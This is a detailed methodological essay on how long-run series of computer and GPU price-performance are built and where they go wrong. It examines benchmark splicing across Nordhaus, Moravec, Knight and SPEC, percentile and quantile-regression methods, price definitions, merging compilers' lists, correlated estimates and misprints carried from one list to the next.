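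The best point on a chart may be a prediction. The last point on Jurvetson's chart is for 2026 and is based on what a chip by the company Mythic could do with a newer manufacturing process. Listing the same chip at several speeds also gives it several chances at a record. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post that argues for faster growth than the usual estimates, lists Nvidia's H100 twice. At its 16-bit speed, the H100 offers less performance per dollar than a $270 gaming card in the same table, but at its 8-bit speed it leads the table by more than 50%.

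### Percentiles, equal samples and quantile regression

One remedy is to track a high percentile instead of the best machine. In a normal distribution, the 95th percentile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the average no matter how many machines the compiler records. A few implausibly cheap listings also have little effect on it. AI Impacts takes this approach with its trimmed street prices.

The percentile has to be taken over the whole market, though. An earlier AI Impacts study, from 2017, used archived copies of PassMark's page of the best-value GPUs. AI Impacts distrusted the very best values because they appeared and disappeared, whereas a real advance should still be on sale a year later. It therefore took the 95th percentile of the top 50 and found a tenfold improvement every 12 years. But the 95th percentile of a top 50 is roughly the third-best card, whether PassMark tracks 200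 cards or 2,000, so most of the coverage bias remains.

Percentiles also need many machines in each period. With only ten, the 95th percentile differs little from the best machine. And percentiles lose the main advantage of the running best, which is that ordinary machines can be left out of the data without affecting it. If a list has ten outstanding machines for an early year, and ten equally good ones plus 90 ordinary ones for a later year, the best machine stays about the same while the 95th percentile falls. McCallum's choice of machines from 1953 suggests this is a real risk for old computers.

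Another remedy is to use the same number of machines from every period. If the year with the fewest machines has two, the compiler draws two at random from each year, keeps the better one, and averages the results over many draws. Each year then has the same expected lead of 0.28 orders of magnitude, so the bias disappears if the lists are random samples. However, the trend no longer describes the frontier, because the better of two random machines is far from the best of 100. The years with few machines also stay as noisy as before. Taking the top 100 of each year, as Berdahl and colleagues did for marathons, is not equivalent, because 100 finishers are a more select group in a field of 50,000 than in a field of 500.

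Quantile regression fits a percentile line to all the machines at once, without dividing them into periods. For the 90th percentile, it picks the a and g that minimise the sum of

- 0.9 × distance, for each machine above the line
- 0.1 × distance, for each machine below the line

Raising the line slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.9 times the rise for every machine above it and increases the penalty by 0.1 times the rise for every machine below it. These changes cancel out when nine times as many machines lie below the line as above it, so the line marks the 90th percentile. The method works well with uneven dates, and a wildly wrong price above the line affects the result no more than a slightly wrong one.

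The main drawback of quantile regression is that it estimates the slope less precisely than ordinary least squares. With normal scatter, the standard error of the slope is 1.7 times that of least squares for the 90th percentile, 2.1 times for the 95th and 3.7 times for the 99th. Matching the precision of least squares at the 95th percentile takes more than four times as many machines. Like other percentile methods, quantile regression is also less reliable when early lists contain mostly outstanding machines.

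Neither AI Impacts nor Epoch AI used quantile regression, but it would suit the question of whether ordinary GPUs caught up with the best ones. Applied to all 470 chips, it would estimate the 90th percentile's growth rate with a standard error of about 0.010. The gap Epoch AI found, 0.020, is only twice that standard error, so even quantile regression might not answer the question.

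## Putting an adding machine and a modern processor on one scale

No researcher has given the same test to machines of every period, because no useful test would suit them all. An adding machine from 1905 cannot run a chess program, and the time a modern processor takes to add two numbers is a poor guide to how fast it compresses a video. Long series therefore use several tests in turn and splice the results together, which requires at least one machine rated on both the old test and the new one. If that machine scores 80 on the old test and 10 on the new one, the researcher multiplies every new score by 8 to put it on the old scale.

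Converting scores from one test to the other with a single factor leaves comparisons within each test unchanged, but every comparison between machines scored on different tests depends on that factor. The factor is right for all machines only if they all have the same ratio between the two scores, and they don't. If the logarithms of these ratios have a standard deviation of s, averaging them over k machines that took both tests gives a standard error of s/√k. With s = 0.1 orders of magnitude, one shared machine leaves a typical error of 26 percent, and ten leave 8 percent. More machines don't help if newer designs all do relatively better on the new test, because the factor then depends on when the shared machines were built.

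### From addition times to SPEC

Nordhaus linked the following measures into one index, in which a clerk with pencil and paper has a speed of 1.

| Measure | Period | What determines the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Addition time | To about 1944 | Seconds to add two numbers of a fixed length |
| Moravec's formula | Clerks, calculators and early computers | Addition and multiplication times, memory, word length |
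| Knight's formula | 1944–1972 | The same, plus input and output, with a measured mix of operations |
| MIPS | 1944 to the 1980s | Machine instructions per second |
| Dhrystone | 1984–1990 | Time to run a short program of whole-number operations |
| SPEC and other suites | 1993 onwards | Time to run a set of real applications |

Almost all commercial machines before the Second World War were built for addition, so addition time is a natural place to start. But it gives no credit for fast multiplication or for memory. Moravec's formula includes both, and it also works for a clerk:

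power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator estimates how much information one operation handles, in bits. A machine that uses longer numbers, or can fetch them from more places, has more possible next states, so each operation carries more information. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Multiplying the result by 0.05 converts bits per second into instructions per second, on a scale where the VAX 11/780 runs at 1 MIPS.

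The ENIAC, for example, held 20 ten-digit numbers (40 bits each) and took 0.2 milliseconds to add and 2.8 milliseconds to multiply.

- Information per operation: 6 + log₂(20) + 40/2 = 30.3 bits
- Average time: (7 × 0.2 + 2.8) / 8 = 0.525 milliseconds
- Power: 30.3 / 0.000525 = about 57,800 bits per second
- In MIPS: 57,800 × 0.05 = 2,890 instructions per second, or 0.00289 MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the ENIAC exactly this rating. Nordhaus's 2002 draft uses the full word length in the formula instead of half, which would raise the ENIAC to 0.0048 MIPS. Most of this change cancels out when both machines in a comparison are rated with the same formula, but it does not cancel where two different measures are joined.

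Knight based his formula on real programs. He counted how often five kinds of operation occurred in about 100 scientific problems on IBM's 704 and 7090 and in nine commercial programs on the IBM 705. Nordhaus could find no trace of these data. He summarises the formula as

power ≈ 10⁶ × √[(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)]

but leaves out the square root in the 2007 paper. With the root, a machine that does everything twice as fast rates only 41 percent higher. Without it, doubling the memory doubles the rating even if the machine gets no faster. Neither is plausible, so the root probably belongs on the memory term alone. The index need not have suffered, because Nordhaus could take Knight's own ratings for most computers of the period.

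MIPS is simpler, but it counts a division the same as an addition and does not account for the length of the numbers. The most careful studies therefore weighted instructions by how often computer centres used them.

Testers calculated later "MIPS" ratings by running Dhrystone and dividing the score by the VAX's, not by counting instructions. The VAX scored 1,758 on version 1.1 of the program and 1,657 on version 2.1, so the choice of version alone changes a rating by 6 percent.

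Since the 1990s the main benchmark suites have come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a consortium of computer vendors. Its 2000 suite includes chess, face recognition and quantum chromodynamics, a branch of particle physics. An ideal index would weight tasks by their economic importance, but SPEC weights them equally, including the particle physics that few households do on a PC. Nordhaus thinks his chain understates progress, if anything, because each test contains only tasks that were feasible at the time, and early machines could not have run a modern set of tasks at any price.

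### How errors at the joins add up

Suppose a series has five joins, each typically wrong by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, in a random direction. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is √5 × 0.30, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. Spread over 60 years, that is about 0.011 orders of magnitude a year. Nordhaus's average rate since 1945 is about 0.195 a year, so the long-run trend would be off by about 6 percent. If all five errors went in the same direction, the total would be 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 0.025 a year.

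An error in joining the results of two different performance tests distorts the trend more over a single decade than over a longer period. If one join is wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate for the surrounding ten years changes by 0.03 orders of magnitude per year. Researchers also tend to change tests when the machines change, so errors at the joins coincide with real changes in the trend.

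The 1970s are an example. Nordhaus stops using Knight's formula in about 1975, and the slowest postwar decade in his regression runs from 1975 to 1985, at 0.094 orders of magnitude a year against 0.158 in the decade before. A factor-of-four error in joining Knight's formula to the measure that replaced it could produce that gap. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but Nordhaus could not find the cause of the slowdown.

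In the 2002 draft, Nordhaus applies Moravec's formula to a machine that adds 20 million 32-bit numbers per second and gets one million units of power, but the formula as published gives about 32 million. He seems to have divided by the word length of 32 bits in the example but not in the formula. This would be harmless if he used one version throughout, but using different versions on either side of a join would shift the series by 1.5 orders of magnitude.

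The comparison with a human clerk is another source of uncertainty. Nordhaus puts the VAX at 150 million times the speed of manual calculation, whereas Moravec's figures give 84 million. Both define the VAX as 1 MIPS, so the whole difference of 0.25 orders of magnitude comes from how they extend the scale back to manual calculation.

### Nordhaus's checks

Nordhaus and Weese compared their index with other tests. They first looked at 30 personal computers from December 1998 to November 1999 that had scores on both SYSmark98 and WorldBench, two suites of office and home software. In logarithmic terms, performance per dollar grew 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and 24 percent on WorldBench. The standard errors were 22 and 19 percentage points, so neither rate differs significantly from zero.

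The gap between the rates could still be real. Both calculations use the same machines and prices, so odd prices affect both alike. But over 11 months, a gap of 14 points a year is a difference of only about 13 percent in the scores. The organisations behind the tests could not explain the difference.

A second comparison covered seven machines from 1995 and 1996, and SPEC and WorldBench agreed almost perfectly, at 67 and 66 percent a year.

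In the third comparison, which covered 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 52 percent a year on a spliced series of WorldBench versions and 62 percent a year on Nordhaus's index. The standard errors were only 2 and 3 points this time, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the two series used different machines. Over the decade, the gap adds up to a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. Two reasonable measures of the same kind of computer can therefore diverge by more than the factor of two assumed above, even in a well-recorded period.

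Nordhaus also tested the whole chain at once. The economist Ray Fair ran a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. According to Nordhaus, the Dell is then 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a clerk by Moravec's formula and 4.1 × 10¹¹ times as powerful by the spliced index. The two estimates differ by 15 percent after more than a century of progress.

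The published timings do not quite support this. Nordhaus's standard clerk, who takes 7 seconds to add and 80 to multiply, averages 16.1 seconds per operation. The Dell averages 0.35 billionths of a second, so it is 46 billion times as fast. Its longer numbers and larger memory increase this ratio by a factor of a little over three, if it has 32-bit words and 256 megabytes. The result is about 1.5 × 10¹¹, roughly a third of Nordhaus's figure and 0.44 orders of magnitude below the index. Over 60 years, that discrepancy averages only 0.007 orders of magnitude a year.

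The Dell's speed is also a little suspicious. The computer did almost two additions per clock cycle, which could mean that the compiler had removed some of the work in Fair's program.

This kind of check can detect a net drift between the two ends of the chain, but not errors that cancel. If one join were too high by a factor of five and a later one too low by the same factor, the Dell would still get the right rating, even though the growth rates between those joins would be badly wrong. The check also uses Moravec's formula at both ends, so it does not test whether the formula gives the right credit for memory and word length. It covers only arithmetic on one machine and does not include prices.

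### Extending the series to 2022

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) continued Nordhaus's work using the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of SPEC's processor tests. SPEC scores integer and floating-point programs separately. For each type, it measures how fast a computer finishes a single task and how many tasks it completes in a given time (throughput). Processors with many cores do much better on throughput because they can work on several tasks at once.

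Most conversions between tests relied on a single computer. A Cisco server scored 9.86 on the 2017 integer test for single tasks and 83 on the 2006 version, so all 2017 scores were multiplied by 83/9.86, or 8.4. Two further conversions, by factors of 116 and 6.1, put the scores on the scale of the 1992 version, on which the VAX scores 1, so a 2017 score of 10 becomes about 59,000.

SPEC warns that "there is no universal formula" for converting between its 2000 and 2006 results. Coyle and Hampton add that the test programs changed in memory use and running time, and that one of the shared machines, a Sun server, ran different operating systems in different versions.

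They then matched the scores to chip prices, which left between 204 and 299 observations per test. The table shows how fast the price of computation fell, in orders of magnitude per year. A minus sign means the price rose.

| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, throughput | 0.254 | 0.109 | 0.051 |
| Integer, single task | 0.110 | 0.062 | 0.024 |
| Floating-point, throughput | 0.260 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
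| Floating-point, single task | 0.155 | 0.083 | −0.061 |
| Average | 0.195 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.168–0.222 | 0.081–0.099 | 0.003–0.025 |
| Tenfold time for the average, years | 5.1 | 11 | 71 |

Coyle and Hampton calculate these rates from base-10 logarithms but express them as percentages. Their figure of 19.5 percent a year for the first period corresponds to a price fall of 36 percent a year. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so the same decline would be 45 percent in his tables.

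The estimate of 71 years for a tenfold improvement depends heavily on the one test that got more expensive. Without that test, the average for 2015 to 2022 is 0.039 orders of magnitude per year, or tenfold in 26 years. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computation raised the price of chips with good floating-point performance, and that shortages after 2020 raised it further.

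The splice could also have contributed to the increase in cost. The 2017 version lets floating-point programs spread over many cores even in the single-task test. The Cisco server scored 116 on it, against 153 on the 2006 version, so the conversion factor is only 1.3. That factor would underrate later chips with fewer cores than the Cisco server. But the splice is probably not the main cause, because converted speeds on this test still rose by 0.058 a year after 2015 in the larger sample of 4,902 results, which includes chips without a price. The increase in cost must come mostly from the prices, or from which chips had a price.

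The dates of the trend breaks matter too. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 in advance. When they used 2006, 2013 and 2017 instead, the price of computation fell at an average rate of 0.150 a year up to 2006 and 0.125 a year from then until 2013. It then rose by 0.020 a year until 2017 and fell by 0.064 a year afterwards. So the most recent years could show either near-stagnation or a moderate recovery, depending on the dates chosen. The last break also falls in the year when SPEC introduced a new version of its benchmark. Because the fitted trend can change slope at a break but cannot jump, any error in joining the old and new versions would appear as a change in slope.

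Coyle and Hampton combined their processor index with Epoch AI's GPU data. They had no figures for how much computing people did on each kind of chip, so they assumed three sets of weights. If GPUs accounted for 1 percent of use in 2006 and that share grew 10 percent a year, the combined price fell by 0.019 a year from 2015 to 2022. If the share grew 30 percent a year, the price fell by 0.083 a year. With weights from the Top500 list of supercomputers, it fell by 0.059 a year.

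The combined index's 0.083 is slightly higher than the 0.081 for GPUs alone. This can happen because a shift towards the chip whose price has fallen further lowers the average even when neither price changes. A combined index of this kind therefore measures the shift as well as hardware progress.

### From MIPS to FLOP/s

Researchers often need to convert speeds from MIPS to FLOP/s, because AI training consists mostly of floating-point arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom compared the two measures for machines in McCallum's list and found that FLOP/s grew roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89. At that exponent, a computer with 10 times the MIPS has about 7.8 times the FLOP/s (10^0.89).

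The exponent explains only about a third of the difference in growth rate between their two price-performance trends. In their data, MIPS grew tenfold every 7.1 years, and MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years because machines also became cheaper. Applying the exponent to speed and keeping the same fall in price gives a tenfold gain in FLOP/s per dollar every 6.1 years. The measured figure was 7.7 years, so the rest of the difference must have another cause, such as the smaller set of machines with LINPACK speeds.

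The true exponent may be 1. Least squares assumes that the variable on the horizontal axis, here MIPS, contains no errors, and any errors in it make the fitted line too flat. The logarithms of the two speeds have a correlation of 0.79, so fitting MIPS to FLOP/s instead would give an exponent of 0.89/0.79², or 1.43. The true value could lie anywhere between 0.89 and 1.43, depending on which measure is noisier. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted five-year stretches separately, the more reliable exponents were all close to 1.

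MIPS and FLOP/s cannot be reliably converted into each other for individual machines. The ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varied by at least two orders of magnitude, and expensive computers tended to have fewer FLOP/s per MIPS than cheap ones. Nordhaus still needed a single factor to compare supercomputers with PCs, so he counted each floating-point operation as 475 of his units. One VAX instruction is worth 150 units on his scale, which makes a floating-point operation equal to about three instructions. Such a factor can roughly place a supercomputer on the same scale as a PC, but a trend should use either MIPS or FLOP/s throughout.

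### Chip or whole computer

Prices must be comparable too. In late 2005 Intel's Pentium 4 630 cost $218, while the Dell OptiPlex that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for the disk, case, software, assembly and so on. A data series that switched from whole computers to chips in 2005 would therefore show a 3.7-fold improvement, or 0.57 orders of magnitude, even if the hardware had not improved. Spread over ten years, that is 0.057 orders of magnitude a year, more than half the rate Coyle and Hampton found for 2005 to 2015. They therefore warn that their chip prices are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's computer prices.

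Even a consistent series of whole computers shows a slower price decline than computation alone if computation makes up a shrinking share of the price. Nordhaus supposes that this share was 100 percent for a DEC PDP-8 in 1965 and 25 percent for a PC in 2005. Leaving out the other components would then change the price decline from 45 to 48 percent a year, a difference of 0.015 orders of magnitude a year. Whether to include them depends on the purpose. A processor needs memory and a power supply to work, but a company filling a datacenter does not buy a DVD drive for every chip.

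### Purchase price or hourly cost

A purchase price cannot describe a clerk, who has to be paid by the hour. This is why Nordhaus uses hourly costs:

hourly cost = price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) / hours of use per year + operating cost

Most of the cost of using early machines is operating cost. With Nordhaus's 10 percent rates and 2,000 hours of use a year, an adding machine bought for $300 would cost 3 cents an hour, while a clerk paid $8 a week to operate it would cost about 20 cents an hour. If the machine makes the clerk six times as fast, price-performance improves 5.2-fold over hand calculation. Moravec instead lists purchase costs, in 1997 dollars, of $142,000 for hand calculation and $137,000 for a 1929 Burroughs machine. These figures must include the operator in some way, but he does not explain how.

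Nordhaus's prices are probably costs per second of use, while the other sources divide the purchase price by speed. This difference also seems to explain why Nordhaus's figures looked wrong to AI Impacts, by about seven orders of magnitude in one chart. On the same assumptions, one second of machine time costs 1/36,000,000 of the purchase price, a difference of 7.6 orders of magnitude.

A constant factor like this does not affect the growth rate, and neither do the interest and depreciation rates as long as they stay constant. Coyle and Hampton tested an interest rate that gradually falls from 10 percent to 3 percent by 2021. With that change, the price of computation fell by an average of 0.206, 0.098 and 0.020 orders of magnitude a year in their three periods, instead of 0.195, 0.090 and 0.014. The differences are small, but the last rate is more than 40 percent higher.

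### The inflation index

Nordhaus, like Coyle and Hampton, adjusts the main series for inflation with the price index for gross domestic product (GDP), whereas many other compilers use consumer prices. Between 1979 and 2001, US consumer prices rose about 2.4-fold and the GDP index about 2.1-fold, a difference of 0.003 orders of magnitude a year.

Adjusting for wages makes a larger difference over long periods. Nordhaus's seven-trillion-fold fall since 1850 is relative to other prices. Relative to wages, the price of computation fell by a factor of 73 trillion, ten times as much, because an hour of work bought far more in 2006 than in 1850. The wage figure measures how much computation an hour's pay can buy. Nordhaus sees a further advantage in using wages, since a general price index includes computer prices and so partly adjusts them by themselves. Using wages adds 0.0065 orders of magnitude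 a year to measured growth, which is about 3 percent of the growth rate since 1945 but would be a large share of the slow progress before then.

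## Merging lists made by different compilers

No compiler covered every period, so a long record of computer prices has to combine several lists. Merging them adds machines and years, but the compilers may have defined a price, a date or even a machine differently, and they often copied from each other.

The analyst first converts the speeds to one unit, applies the same definitions of date and price to every list, matches the names, removes duplicates, compares the machines that appear in more than one list, and only then fits a trend.

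### Dates, prices and names

Knight dated each computer by its delivery to the first user, while another compiler might use the announcement a year earlier. With price-performance growing by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, that difference alone would make computers in the second list appear to offer 32 percent more performance per dollar than those in Knight's list for the same year.

Mixing nominal and inflation-adjusted prices does more harm, because the error grows with time. McCallum recorded nominal prices, and leaving them unadjusted would lower the growth rate for 1979 to 2001 by about 0.017.

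Matching system names across lists is harder than converting units. The blog The Shape of Code merged four sets of performance ratings, mostly for computers from the 1950s to the early 1980s, and found 1,306 entries for 1,111 different systems. One set contained results from Whetstone, a test program for scientific work, and the blog kept only the Fortran results because the same test gave lower scores in another language, Algol 60. It took the system names from an online catalogue and notes that some misspellings may remain. Each missed match counts one machine as two and removes a machine that could have been used to measure how the two lists differ.

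Whether two entries count as duplicates sometimes depends on the definition used. McCallum's list includes the IBM 1401 twice for 1960, once with card equipment for $104,886 and once with magnetic tape for $271,234. The card version offers about 65 percent more speed per dollar. The list also includes Amdahl's 470V/7 mainframe at $3.7 million in 1977 and at $1.7 million in 1983, after a price cut. A study of release prices should drop the 1983 row, but a study of what buyers paid in each year needs it.

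If two lists give different figures for the same machine, the analyst needs a rule for settling on one, such as taking the average. Always keeping the lower price would make machines that appear in both lists look like better value than the rest.

### How 636 GPU records became 470

For its 2022 study, Epoch AI merged the Median Group's list of 223 GPUs with a list of 413 by Sun and colleagues. It removed duplicates and treated versions with essentially the same specifications as one product, so Nvidia's Tesla K40c and K40d count once. It also dropped GPUs from before 2006. These steps reduced the combined list from 636 entries to 470.

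Epoch AI does not break down the 166 removals by reason. Its appendix names 15 GPUs from before 2006, and if that list is complete, about 150 of the removals were duplicates. The merged list has only 57 more GPUs than the larger original list, which by the square-root rule narrows the error bars by about 6 percent. The duplicates may have been more useful than the additions, because they allow a direct check of one compiler's data against the other's. Epoch AI plotted the two lists but did not report how closely they agreed on the GPUs they shared.

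There were three reasons for the cut at 2006:

- **Different hardware.** The older chips came before the changes that made GPUs useful for general computing. CUDA, Nvidia's software for that purpose, did not exist until 2007.
- **No way to check the speeds.** Epoch AI looked for the older chips' specifications and found a FLOP/s figure for only one of the 15, the chip in the Xbox 360. It did not know where the Median Group had got the others.
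- **Odd values.** In Epoch AI's words, the older data "just looks fishy in the graph".

Distance from the trend line is a weak reason on its own for removing data points, because removing outlying points makes any line appear to fit better. Missing specifications are a good reason that does not depend on the trend.

Errors in a few old records could have changed the result. Suppose the 470 GPUs are spread evenly over 15 years and the 15 older ones date from 2003 on average. If the speeds of those 15 were all wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, including them would move the growth rate from 0.122 to about 0.107 or 0.137, both outside Epoch AI's 95 percent interval.

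Epoch AI also found 20 GPUs whose listed 16-bit speed was about 60 times lower than their 32-bit speed. On every other GPU, the 16-bit speed was at least as high as the 32-bit speed. Epoch AI deleted the 20 figures as probable errors, but some may have been correct, because Nvidia designed the GeForce GTX 1080 and other gaming cards of 2016 to run 16-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed. Deleting them was still sensible, because the owner of such a card would use 32-bit arithmetic instead, and a factor of 60 is equivalent to almost 15 years of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated.

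### Giving each list its own intercept

Even after this cleaning, one compiler's figures may be consistently higher than another's. A simple model for this gives each list its own starting level and all lists the same growth rate:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a_c + g × year + error

Here a_c is the intercept for list c. The difference between two intercepts is the compiler offset. Least squares then gives

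g = Σ(tᵢ − t̄_c)(yᵢ − ȳ_c) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄_c)²

This is the usual slope formula, except that it measures each machine against the average date and average logarithm of its own list. If a list's values are all too high by the same factor, that error no longer affects the growth rate. However, the model also leaves out any growth between one list's average date and the next.

The resulting error in the trend is large when the lists cover different periods. Suppose two lists have 100 machines each, one spread evenly over 1950 to 1970 and the other over 1995 to 2015, so their centres are 45 years apart. If the later list's values are too high by half an order of magnitude, the error spread over those 45 years is 0.5/45, or 0.011 orders of magnitude a year. The slope of a single line fitted to all 200 machines is too high by nearly as much, 0.010 a year.

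With a scatter of 0.5, that line has a standard error of 0.0015, so the estimate is off by almost seven standard errors. Separate intercepts remove the bias but quadruple the standard error to 0.0061.

Estimates of the compiler offset also assume that growth was equally fast in the gap between the lists. If price-performance grew 0.02 orders of magnitude a year faster from 1970 to 1995 than within either list, the later machines would be half an order of magnitude above the level expected from the earlier ones. The model would then estimate a compiler offset of 0.5 even though there was none. The two lists alone are not enough to distinguish faster growth from a compiler offset.

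Comparing the ratings of machines that appear in both lists can separate differences between the compilers from growth over time. Each machine has the same date in both lists, so growth cannot explain a difference between its two ratings.

### Eight machines with two ratings

McCallum's list includes eight IBM computers with ratings from both Lias and Knight, in thousands of operations per second.

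| Machine | Year | Lias | Knight | Knight / Lias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360/30 | 1965 | 36 | 11.65 | 0.32 |
| 360/40 | 1965 | 70 | 40.91 | 0.58 |
| 360/50 | 1965 | 158 | 166.9 | 1.06 |
| 370/135 | 1972 | 161 | 172.2 | 1.07 |
| 370/145 | 1971 | 300 | 445.8 | 1.49 |
| 370/155 | 1971 | 550 | 1,203 | 2.19 |
| 360/65 | 1965 | 568 | 1,061 | 1.87 |
| 370/165 | 1971 | 1,900 | 3,515 | 1.85 |

Knight rates slow machines lower than Lias does and fast machines higher. If Lias rates one machine ten times as high as another, Knight rates it about 30 times as high. These differences largely cancel in the average, where Knight's ratings are 12 percent higher (0.05 orders of magnitude, with a standard error of 0.10), so the average alone does not show that the two sets need correction.

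This affects growth rates because later machines are usually faster. From the 360 series of 1965 to the 370 series of 1971 and 1972, speed grows by 0.31 orders of magnitude more on Knight's ratings than on Lias's, or about 0.05 a year. Eight machines from one maker are a small sample, but the pattern is clear enough to rule out a constant offset.

McCallum used whichever rating he had, which made his list inconsistent. It gives the IBM 360/65 1.06 MIPS, based on Knight's rating, and the 360/75 0.84 MIPS, based on Lias's. But Lias rated both machines, and rated the 360/75 as 23 percent faster.

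The Shape of Code combined its four sets with a random-effects model that has one effect for each system and one for each rating method. It found that the methods are related linearly on a logarithmic scale, but a single effect per method can correct only a constant ratio between methods, not one that changes with speed. The model also has no term for the year, so if one set contains newer, faster machines, their higher speed can be counted as an effect of the rating method.

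The blog says it has no reliable way to calculate error bars for the combined ratings. It also says speed grew by a factor of 5.5 a year, which must be a mistake, because thirty years at that rate would multiply speed by 10²².

### Which lists descend from which

The best-known long-run lists share much of their data.

| List | Older lists behind it | What the compiler added |
|---|---|---|
| McCallum | Knight, Lias | Prices and ratings from the trade press, benchmark results |
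| Nordhaus, 2001 | Moravec | Research on early calculators |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | Moravec, Knight, Weik, McCallum | More early machines, and those after 2003 |
| Koh and Magee | Mostly Moravec | Some further machines |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber, for MIRI | Koh and Magee | Newer processors from four hardware websites |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum | – |

In 2015, AI Impacts compared four long-run efforts to measure hardware price-performance: Nordhaus's 2001 paper, Sandberg and Bostrom's, Muehlhauser and Rieber's, and Wikipedia's table. In the first three, MIPS per dollar, or Nordhaus's roughly equivalent unit, has grown tenfold about every 5, 5.6 and 5 years, respectively, since the 1940s. AI Impacts called these results fairly consistent, but noted that the two 5-year estimates draw on similar data. It considered the other two efforts more independent, though it suspected that they used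 similar sources too.

Nordhaus's 2007 paper is even less independent. It relies on Knight for early computers and on McCallum for later ones, so it also shares sources with Sandberg and Bostrom. If Knight got a price wrong in 1966, the error could appear in both Nordhaus's data and theirs.

Lists of estimates can also contain duplicates. AI Impacts adopted Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years as its own figure for long-run growth in FLOP/s per dollar. Epoch AI then listed the figure twice in its review of earlier work, once under Sandberg and Bostrom and once under AI Impacts.

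### What three related estimates are worth

Suppose that k estimates have the same standard error σ and that each pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum is kσ² plus k(k − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by k² gives

variance of the average = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Related estimates tend to err in the same direction, so they lie close to each other even when all are far from the truth. An analyst who calculates the standard error of their average from their spread therefore understates it by a factor of √([1 + (k − 1)ρ] / (1 − ρ)), where k is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

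| Correlation ρ | What three estimates count as | Standard error of the average, relative to one estimate | True standard error, relative to the one their spread suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.73 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.6 |

Adding more correlated estimates soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the average cannot fall below about 0.71σ, however many estimates are included.

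The overlap between two lists gives a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between their growth rates. If two equally long lists share a fraction f of their machines, with identical figures and a similar spread of dates, ρ is about f. For 1990 to 1994, 79 percent of the speeds in Nordhaus's 2002 draft come from Moravec.

The three MIPS estimates give growth rates of 0.189, 0.192 and 0.179. Their average is 0.187, and their spread suggests a standard error of 0.004 if they are independent. If the correlation is 0.8 between the two Moravec-based estimates and 0.2 between each of those and Sandberg and Bostrom's, the average correlation is 0.4 and the standard error rises to 0.007. The three are then equivalent to about 1.7 independent estimates. These correlations are guesses, because nobody has published a count of the machines the lists share.

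Lists that share an earlier source can still produce different forecasts. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) forecast when computers could simulate a human brain. He fitted S-shaped curves, which eventually level off, to resampled versions of Koh and Magee's data and ran 100,000 scenarios. In an appendix, he repeated the analysis with Nordhaus's 2001 data.

The median dates of success, 2064 and 2059, are close, but they exclude scenarios in which hardware never becomes good enough. Those made up 20 percent of scenarios with Koh and Magee's data and 51 percent with Nordhaus's. When they are included, the chance of success by the median date is 40 percent with Koh and Magee's data and about 25 percent with Nordhaus's. The median forecasts of computing power per dollar in 2100 differ by 12 orders of magnitude.

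### How errors travel

AI Impacts used Tabula, a program that extracts tables from PDFs, to copy the data from Nordhaus's 2001 paper into a spreadsheet, and checked only that a chart of the copied data looked like the original. This check can catch copying mistakes but not errors in the original data.

The 2001 chart's axis differs from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude, probably because it uses hourly costs instead of purchase prices rather than because of an error. Nordhaus's 2007 paper supports this. It gives the labour cost of hand calculation as 278 hours, the time a clerk doing one computation per second needs for a million computations. Joining his series to another without converting it would still create a jump equal to 37 years of progress.

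Nordhaus's 2007 paper has a misprint in its table of medians by period. The table gives the cost of computing for 1950–59 as 7.64E+01, or $76.40 per million units, compared with $25.70 for the 1940s and $0.0338 for the 1960s. By these figures, the cost would have tripled in the 1950s and then fallen 2,260-fold. But the paper's table of growth rates shows logarithmic declines of 38.9 percent a year and then 42.7 percent. Those rates require 7.64E–01, or $0.764, so the exponent has the wrong sign.

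A neighbouring column, which lists the same costs in hours of work, confirms the correction. Dividing the dollar costs by the hours gives an hourly wage, in 2006 dollars, of $8 for the 1940s and $12 for the 1960s. For the 1950s, the wage is $1,078 with the printed figure and $11 with the corrected one.

The same check reveals a second misprint. The implied wage for the 1980s is $1.45, compared with about $14 to $15 for the decades on either side. Here the error is in the hours, which should be 3.27E–06 rather than the printed 3.27E–05, since only the smaller number fits the published growth rate. Nordhaus evidently calculated the rates from correct data, so the misprints affect only people who copy the table.

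Corrections to a list do not always reach later lists built on it. Nagy and colleagues found incorrect data for a 2001 supercomputer, the AlphaServer SC ES45, in Koh and Magee's 2006 list. Magee confirmed the error in 2009, and Nagy and colleagues left the machine out of their 2011 analysis. An error like this matters more than usual in a series of record-setters, and this one was near the end of the series, where a single point has high leverage on the fitted trend. In 2014 Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's list for MIRI without mentioning the correction. AI Impacts then had to fix a typo in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data before it could redraw their chart.

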